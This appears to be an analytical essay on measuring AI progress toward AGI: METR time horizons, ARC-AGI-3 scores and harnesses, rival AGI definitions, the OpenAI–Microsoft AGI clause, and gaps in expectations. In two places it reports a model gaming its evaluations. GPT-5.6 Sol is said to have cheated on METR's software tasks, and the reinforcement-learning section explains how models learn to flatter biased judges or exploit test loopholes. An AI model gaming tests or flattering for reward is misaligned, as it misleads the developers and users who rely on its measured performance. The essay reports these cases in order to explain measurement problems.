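GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% mainly because METR had changed the tasks. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 131 days on the new tasks (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old ones. Doubling every 131 days is about sevenfold growth a year. METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, but its estimate from 2024 onward was 89 days, or roughly seventeenfold growth a year. Much of the argument about whether progress is accelerating therefore depends on the start date chosen for the trend.

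The exponential shape is not an artefact of METR's method. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in fitting the curves. METR estimates each model's horizon first and then plots it against the release date, and nothing in this forces the points to rise at a steady rate.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* shows how a single data point can change a forecast. When Opus 4.5 was the leading model, with a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. At the trend rate of one doubling every 131 days, that increase would have taken about five and a half months.

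The new point was surprising but poorly measured. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 would have been no better than Opus 4.5. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs some tasks that a model usually fails to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks.

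In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated so often that its estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of those values reliable. By mid-2026, the best-known measure of progress towards AGI could show that the leading models were well ahead of those from a year earlier, but not by how much.

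### Objections to the time horizon

Critics often start with the 50% success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called it a low bar and pointed out that METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He was right about the room for improvement, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours and METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend from a lower starting point.

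The 50% and 80% horizons don't always move together from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, two minutes longer than GPT-5's. A forecaster following the 50% horizon saw it double in under four months, while a user who needed 80% success saw almost no improvement. The 80% horizon matters to forecasters as well. Under tdo's post, another LessWrong user, β-redex, had called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. That curve reached four hours at 80% by the end of 2025.

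Some of this apparent stall may come from the curve fitting. METR's original method gives each model its own β, and its curve for Opus 4.5 puts that newer model slightly below GPT-5 on four-minute tasks, which is hard to believe. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one β for all models predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. In that version, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same rate.

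Marcus and Witkin object that the tasks cover only software and closely related work. Marcus argues that a 16-hour software horizon doesn't show that a model can watch a two-hour film nobody has seen before and discuss its plot sensibly. METR agrees that the software horizon doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The method barely works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply it to video understanding, where the time a task took people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it.

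The software tasks are also tidier than real software work. Witkin notes, as METR had disclosed, that a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR also reports that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

AI companies have since published figures on their own work that indicate the size of this gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The fit is crude, but it suggests that horizons are far shorter on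 real research than on METR's tasks and have been doubling about every five months, close to METR's trend.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of data. Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and found that OpenAI's had grown much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the METR chart implied. Benchmark-based estimates for the best models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. Even so, a gap of at least threefold remains, so Naam's warning about the length of the horizon seems right. Whether Naam is also right about its growth depends on which success rate one follows, as it did with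 Opus 4.5.

The human times are another weak point. Witkin calls METR's sample of people small and biased. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead, and that it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. If every human time were too long by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and METR has timed the longest tasks least.

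Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem. A task that takes people ten times as long is not always much harder for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, without assuming a straight-line relationship to human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps look the same size on METR's chart. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their horizons, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's chart may therefore track software ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. The tasks run out at about 30 hours, so nobody knows whether difficulty flattens or steepens again beyond that, and anyone who extends the line to tasks of months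 or years has to assume an answer.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning without instructions

The nonprofit ARC Prize builds tests around abilities that people have and models lack. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of this ability, because the model may have learned those tasks in training.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name, made up of unfamiliar, abstract, turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 such games and a study of 458 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. For each level, ARC Prize sets the human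 baseline at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. It scores an AI on how efficiently it plays as well as whether it finishes, so an AI that finishes through extensive trial and error scores poorly.

In the spring of 2026, the best models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

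| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also kept Astra's internal reasoning from one move to the next and compressed the older parts of long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treated the difference as a reason to distrust the higher score.

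That headline goes too far, because neither feature gives Astra any information about the games. Astra still had to work out the rules, and at maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The scores fit a simpler explanation, which is that Astra loses part of its understanding between moves in the standard harness and has to rebuild it. Extra effort mostly helps with rebuilding (the score with no reasoning is an exception) and makes little difference when there is nothing to rebuild. On the games Astra solved in both setups, keeping its reasoning also cut its token use by 49%.

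The gap does show that an ARC-AGI-3 score measures a model and its harness together. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made that point in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents' developers reported that their harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, though they have an interest in the result. If that is right, some of the apparent leap from under 1% to nearly 100% came from better setups, and earlier models were closer to solving the games than their official scores suggested.

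The better guide among Astra's scores depends on the question. Customers can use the feature that retains reasoning, so 99.9% is closer to what the product can do. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. Deciding what to write down is a separate ability that matters in any long piece of work. Judging by the 62.7% score, Astra seems to have still been much weaker at it than at learning rules.

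ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. By its definition, an AGI must be able to learn these games as efficiently as people do, but a system that can do so isn't necessarily AGI. Unlike most of ordinary life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The efficiency score also counts only the actions taken within a game, so it leaves out what Astra learned in training.

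By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The test can no longer rank the leading models, but it still separates them from smaller ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 2.55%, compared with 81.7% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2.

### Arguing from what models still lack

The reasoning behind ARC-AGI-3 follows a more general pattern. A commentator names an ability that general intelligence requires, shows that current models lack it, and concludes that they are not AGI. The distance to AGI then depends on how hard it is to add the missing ability. Vladimir Nesov argued this way about current models, and the ability he named was learning continuously after release.

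When a company finishes training a model, it normally fixes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The model can still pick things up within a conversation or write notes for later, but an employee usually becomes much better at a job over six months in ways that would be hard to write down. METR's tasks can't measure whether a model would improve like that, because they are self-contained and METR deliberately compares models with people who are new to the work. A model could therefore reach a horizon of a hundred hours and still not improve with experience as an employee does.

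People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether the missing ability is a serious obstacle. If good notes and tools can replace long-term learning, better harnesses may be enough. Astra offers some support for that view. In a harness that let it run code, it wrote its own software for each game, including separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols in a maze with guards. But its score in the standard harness suggests otherwise, because Astra did much worse when it had to rely on its own notes than when it kept its full reasoning, even within single games. Carrying what it had learned through months of varied work would presumably be harder. Neither result comes from a test of learning over months, so they can't settle the question.

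Arguing from missing abilities is weak because each ability gained tends to reveal another gap. ARC Prize had expected efficient use of actions to keep separating people from AI, but Astra closed that gap within about half a year. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier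 had been clearly below it, so this gap may be closing too.

When critics name a new requirement after a model meets an old one, enthusiasts tend to see it as moving the goalposts, and sometimes it is. But some shortcomings can't be seen until earlier ones are fixed. While GPT-4 couldn't build an evaluation, for example, nobody could learn much about its judgement in choosing which one to build. It is fairer to judge critics by whether they said in advance what passing a test would mean, and to give less credit to those who add a requirement only after a model has met the old one. ARC Prize did say in advance, and Marcus's film example is specific enough for someone to check.

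Even when critics are fair, a list of missing abilities is a poor measure of a model's distance from general intelligence. No one has a complete list, and the abilities on it vary enormously in difficulty. Models went from almost no success on ARC-AGI-3 to near-perfect scores in about four months, and nothing in the May scores indicated that this would happen. One real gap is enough to refute the claim that a model is AGI, but it is little help in estimating whether AGI is two years away or twenty. METR's trend does measure progress, with a time horizon for each new model and a rate of growth, but nobody has established what time horizon would amount to AGI, or whether any horizon on software tasks would.

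## What "AGI" means and who gains from the word

To say what time horizon would amount to AGI, a forecaster first needs a definition of AGI, and the best-known definitions measure different things.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a model makes progress by taking over more paid work without a person directing each step.

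Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades a system on how well it performs compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it covers. There are five levels, from Emerging to Superhuman, and the 2023 paper put the chatbots of the time at Emerging. The second level, Competent, requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system can reach a high level while a person still directs it.

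Separating the two scales clears up some arguments. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Someone who rates those early models as Emerging may agree with Agüera y Arcas about everything they could do.

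ARC Prize's definition follows the work of François Chollet, who created the ARC tests. He judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so progress means learning something unfamiliar from less experience (Fletcher and Vu Khan, *Pathways to AGI*, 2026).

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote a list of ten hard tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-worthy discoveries. They regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI.

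### One imagined model, four verdicts

Suppose a new model, working unsupervised, outperforms people at 70% of the paid work they do at a computer. Computer work makes up 60% of all paid work by value, and the model does no physical work, so it outperforms people at 42% of the total. It matches the median skilled adult on six in ten cognitive tasks. It needs ten times as many attempts as a person to learn an unfamiliar game, and it can do five of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks.

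| Definition | What counts as progress | Is the imagined model AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Doing more paid work without direction | Yes if only computer work counts (70%), no if all paid work counts (42%) |
| Levels of AGI | Performing better, or equally well on more kinds of task | Yes, at the second of five levels |
| Chollet | Needing less experience to learn something new | No |
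| Marcus and Brundage | Doing more of the ten tasks | No, because it needs eight and has five |

Everyone in this example agrees about what the model can do. Their definitions would also lead them to judge the next release differently. If the new version learned games as quickly as people do but did no more paid work than the old one, Chollet would see a breakthrough, while the charter's measure would not change. Training it heavily on insurance claims instead would raise the charter's measure but not Chollet's.

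The charter can be read in two ways because it doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the usual meaning narrowed as robotics fell behind. AGI once had to be able to make coffee or fix a car. Most of the field then settled for tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently for most of the economically valuable ones. Two people can therefore use the word in its ordinary sense and mean very different amounts of work.

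### Useful work as the test of AGI

OpenAI's definition is a test of useful output, much like Nilsson's employment test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared Astra with the charter using figures that a customer would also want. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

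Whether a practical user's experience is evidence about AGI therefore depends on the definition. An accountant who finds that a new model can close the month's books unaided has learned something about AGI as the charter defines it, because closing the books is valuable work. The accountant has learned very little about AGI as Chollet defines it without knowing how much bookkeeping the model saw in training.

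The charter's test still differs from the accountant's. It requires a system that can do most economically valuable work, while the accountant needs one job done. The charter's test doesn't mention price, but a firm could reasonably turn down a model that outperforms its staff if it costs more than they do. A system can also displace workers because it is cheap or easy to scale, without matching their thinking, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

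Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If the pay of nurses and care workers doubled, for example, the imagined model's share of valuable work would fall even though the model hadn't changed. That is reasonable for a measure of economic impact but strange for a measure of intelligence.

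Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but that it worked faster, which let him get more done. He also thought it lacked a creative spark.

### Which proposed tests Astra has taken

The AGI Society published its report on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spoken of an "AGI era". Neither had given a definition or a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed.

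| Test | What it covers | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Multi-step workflows | 41.4% |
| Imitation Game (the Turing test) | Conversation like a person's | From earlier GPT models only |
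| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers cannot account for | From earlier GPT models only |

Astra also had ARC-AGI-3 scores from ARC Prize. The AGI Society treated these scores as evidence about several suggested components of general intelligence, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other components.

Convenience explains much of the pattern. A company can run a software benchmark before launch day, but some of the older proposals in the AGI Society's survey require far more. Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and the robot student test requires one to earn a university degree. Astra has no body for the first test, and it had been out for only seven days, too short a time to earn a degree. Its many software scores can't substitute for these missing results, though their absence isn't evidence that Astra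 would fail.

The report also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then did the impressive but separate work of formalising and verifying it.

Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reported Marcus's view that Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Brundage. The two had at least set the pass mark in advance, although Marcus was applying his own test.

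### Whether more evidence could end the argument

Aguilera Briones argues that better models won't by themselves settle the dispute over the word "AGI". The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts", words such as "democracy" that combine a description with a value judgement. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply these words even when they agree on the facts. Aguilera Briones claims only that AGI shares several features with such concepts.

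To show this, Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI into five families according to what they count, and added a sixth position for refusals to define it. The paper rates one example from each family as low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether anyone could turn the definition into a test and whether it specifies which humans to compare with. It separately records who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict and who has the power to certify one.

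The paper then considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance could support this claim, and only for someone who accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. A psychometric definition, which adapts human ability tests, also compares models with a well-educated adult, but it requires them to match that adult across the whole range of abilities. The models tested did not qualify as AGI under this definition because they were very poor at storing long-term memories.

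This is a demonstration by one person, who chose the definitions, did all the scoring and assembled the claim from existing arguments. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says independent scorers still need to try the method. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The negative verdict under Chollet's definition was based on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and models have since come close to perfect scores on its successor.

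The general argument is most convincing for systems like the imagined model, which are strong in some ways and weak in others. It is less convincing at the extremes, where the four definitions agree. None of them counts a pocket calculator as AGI, and all would count a system that did every human job, learned as quickly as people and completed all ten of Marcus and Brundage's tasks. Better models could therefore narrow the dispute even if nobody changed their definition.

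Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that people differ over whether AGI will transform society more because of their beliefs about history and technological change than because of facts about the systems. They read prominent writers and sorted them into two camps. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think this is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. "Skeptics" doubt that AI will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts using different curves, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making.

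According to Fisher and Severini, every position rests on answers to three questions, which science cannot prove:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it?
- Over what period can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stall as bottlenecks accumulate?

Their best example is the long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data in one of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil fitted an exponential curve to the history of technology, but Modis insisted that it was the middle of an S-curve and would level off. Both kinds of curve have led to wrong predictions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off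 at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

The Modis example also counts against Fisher and Severini. His forecast failed when people counted internet users, so evidence can refute a belief about the shape of progress, though it may take decades. The study shows that both camps' writing contains assumptions about history, but reading texts can't measure how much of the disagreement those assumptions cause. Measuring that would take something like showing both camps the same new results and seeing whether their forecasts converged. The study also includes no tests of AI systems, hardly covers practical users, and discusses many arguments that are older than LLMs.

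### The clause that put a price on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) traces the later wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone had been able to decide whether that had happened, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

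The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is hard to enforce in a contract. According to a December 2024 report that Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition doesn't require intelligence, so any software that made enough money could meet it.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) stated that the revenue share would remain until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI published the same terms, which also limited the computing power for any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI before it was declared. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict, which would end its payments to Microsoft, while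 Microsoft would receive them for longer if the verdict came late.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, which is a sensible inference, though the announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Under the new terms, declaring AGI would no longer have reduced OpenAI's payments, so the old clause is a poor explanation for Brockman's remark in September.

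### What a motive can show

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has changed how he talks about AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build it, but by August he was saying the term was not useful. He went further in a Sources podcast episode that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. Information Age quotes him there calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

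Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman about the term but told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to achieve AGI to keep raising funds. At the time, OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Huang has an interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use.

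Critics also have something to gain, though usually less money. An exaggerated claim from a large company gives critics a subject and an audience, and their reputations improve when the claim fails. Marcus had a more personal stake in Astra. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him calling it "pretty impressive". He also found it "extraordinarily vindicating", because in some of its best work Astra built explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had championed for nearly a decade.

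These motives affect how strongly someone's claim counts as evidence, but not whether it is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is AGI under some agreed definition. An independent expert would call it AGI 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't, so hearing the expert say so should raise the listener's estimate to 69%. An executive with shares to sell would call it AGI 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't, so hearing it from the executive should raise the estimate only to 23%. The executive's interest makes the claim almost useless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 20%. If the executive declined to make the claim, the estimate should fall to about 6%.

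The calculation only works when the listener knows which claims serve the speaker's interest, and with OpenAI that is hard to say. Aguilera Briones observes that announcing AGI can help a company raise capital, while delaying the announcement can limit its exposure to regulation. A cynic could therefore attribute Altman's dismissal of the term to self-interest as easily as Brockman's enthusiasm. Since the same suspicion would fit whatever OpenAI said, it can't help anyone decide what is true. Marcus's praise is also hard to weigh. It would normally count for more because he is a critic, but he was praising a method he had promoted himself.

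A speaker's motives matter much less when other people can check the claim. ARC Prize ran Astra through its games and counted the moves, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's account of how efficiently it plays. Huang's announcement gave others nothing comparable to check. According to Business Today, Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", a complaint that would be just as sound coming from a rival chipmaker.

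## Whether different access and experience explain the disagreement

People may also disagree about AI because they have used different systems. Someone who tried a free chatbot a year ago and someone who runs coding agents all day could both describe "AI" accurately and still contradict each other. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, argued in an April 2026 post on X that this was happening on a large scale. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quotes his post on "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability".

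### Karpathy's two groups

One of Karpathy's groups had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the past year and based their view of AI on it. They laughed at its mistakes, for example in viral videos where ChatGPT's voice mode gave a bad answer to a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The other group paid for the best agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had watched agents solve programming problems that would normally take days or weeks. Karpathy thought both groups were describing something real but talking past each other.

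People can form a recent impression of AI from an old model. Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode was running on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product. When a user asked voice mode when its training data ended, the reply was April 2024. People assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one.

Karpathy thought that someone who paid $200 a month for a better model would still miss the largest gains if they mostly used it for search, advice or help with writing, because those gains had come in technical work. A lawyer could therefore report much less progress than a programmer with the same subscription.

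By 2026, some of the heaviest practical users were among the people most struck by the pace of progress, contrary to the common picture of unimpressed users and forecasters excited about trends. Karpathy is one example. According to Axios, he told the *No Priors* podcast that he spent 16 hours a day giving commands to swarms of agents. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with two imagined people. A mid-career manager uses AI for searches and emails and doesn't understand the hype, while an Anthropic data scientist watches it improve all day and is sometimes spooked by it.

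### Why coding improved faster than writing

Karpathy's explanation for the uneven gains is mostly technical. AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming, the score can come from a test that the code either passes or fails, and a computer can run such tests around the clock without anyone reading the code. Nothing similar exists for a letter of condolence or career advice. Either a person judges those, which is slow and expensive, or another model does, and it makes mistakes.

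A judge's mistakes shrink the average difference in score between good and bad attempts, which is what training learns from. Suppose a judge gives each attempt a 1 for good or a 0 for bad, and is wrong with probability e. Good attempts then score 1 − e on average and bad ones score e, so the difference is 1 − 2e. It is 1 with a perfect test, 0.9 with a judge that is wrong 5% of the time, and 0.4 with one that is wrong 30% of the time.

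Random mistakes mainly slow learning, since more attempts average them out. Consistent mistakes are worse because their effect grows with further training. If the judge favors long or flattering answers, the model learns to write them. Software tests have this weakness too, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks showed, but developers can usually find and close the loopholes.

Karpathy's other reason was that businesses pay well for coding agents, so AI companies put more of their people to work on them. Companies can change that priority at any time, but career advice would still be hard to check.

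The weaknesses METR reported in November fit the technical explanation reasonably well, since a program can't easily grade the design of an evaluation or the scoring of a philosophical argument. But METR's trends in fields besides software suggest that models are worse at some other kinds of work than at coding, yet are improving at a similar speed. However, METR can plot a trend only where it can score the tasks, so it has the least evidence on the work that Karpathy thinks is improving slowly.

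### Unequal access, and people who disagree anyway

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in 2026 and about 50 million subscribers, or roughly one paying user in 18. Neither figure measures how many people use agents, since many subscribers probably only chat, and some programmers use agents through an employer or another company's product.

Even paying customers can't use every model, because companies restrict some to selected organisations. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's pledges to slow down, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months as a result.

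Access is clearly unequal enough to produce different opinions, but two people with the same subscription can also have different experiences. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject of the task. An expert and a beginner may therefore give honest but very different reports of the same agent.

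People can also want different things from their work. A passage that Willison (2026) posted in March describes developers who had worked side by side for years, writing code by hand with the same editors. Some loved the craft and others mainly wanted the product to work, but nobody could tell them apart until AI could write the code. Axios describes another group, "resisters", who fit neither of Karpathy's two groups because they understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it.

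Using a strong model for technical work doesn't always change a person's mind about AGI either. Thane Ruthenis remained doubtful after months of using leading models for mathematics and coding, two of the uses Karpathy singled out. That was in September 2025, shortly before coding agents improved sharply, so a later trial might have gone differently. But Gary Marcus was impressed by the much newer Astra and still didn't think it was AGI. People can be impressed by a better model without changing their view of what general intelligence requires.

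### What Anthropic's staff and the American public expect

Karpathy's post described the reactions he saw online. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, provides the best available data on the question. It compares the expectations of US adults with those of Anthropic's own employees. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments between 9 and 12 August.

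Park (2026) explains the study's main questions in a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The researchers listed eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. An Italian news report, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, gives the answers about carrying out a whole scientific study, from design to publication.

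| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already carry out a whole scientific study | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
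| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

The Nobel question was about what AI "will be able to" do. News reports such as NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* turned this into an expectation that AI would make such a discovery, which is a stronger claim.

In the first two rows, which are the most informative, the two groups gave almost the same answer about AI in August 2026 but differed by about 52 percentage points on what it would be able to do by the following year. If the public's low expectations came from having used poor models, adults should have rated current AI lower than the staff did, but they did not do so on the scientific study. TecnoAndroid makes the same argument against privileged access as a full explanation.

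Some of the disagreement is about whether AI will ever be able to do certain tasks, rather than how soon. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of adults thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff. People who think a task is impossible for AI won't predict an earlier date just because progress is faster than expected.

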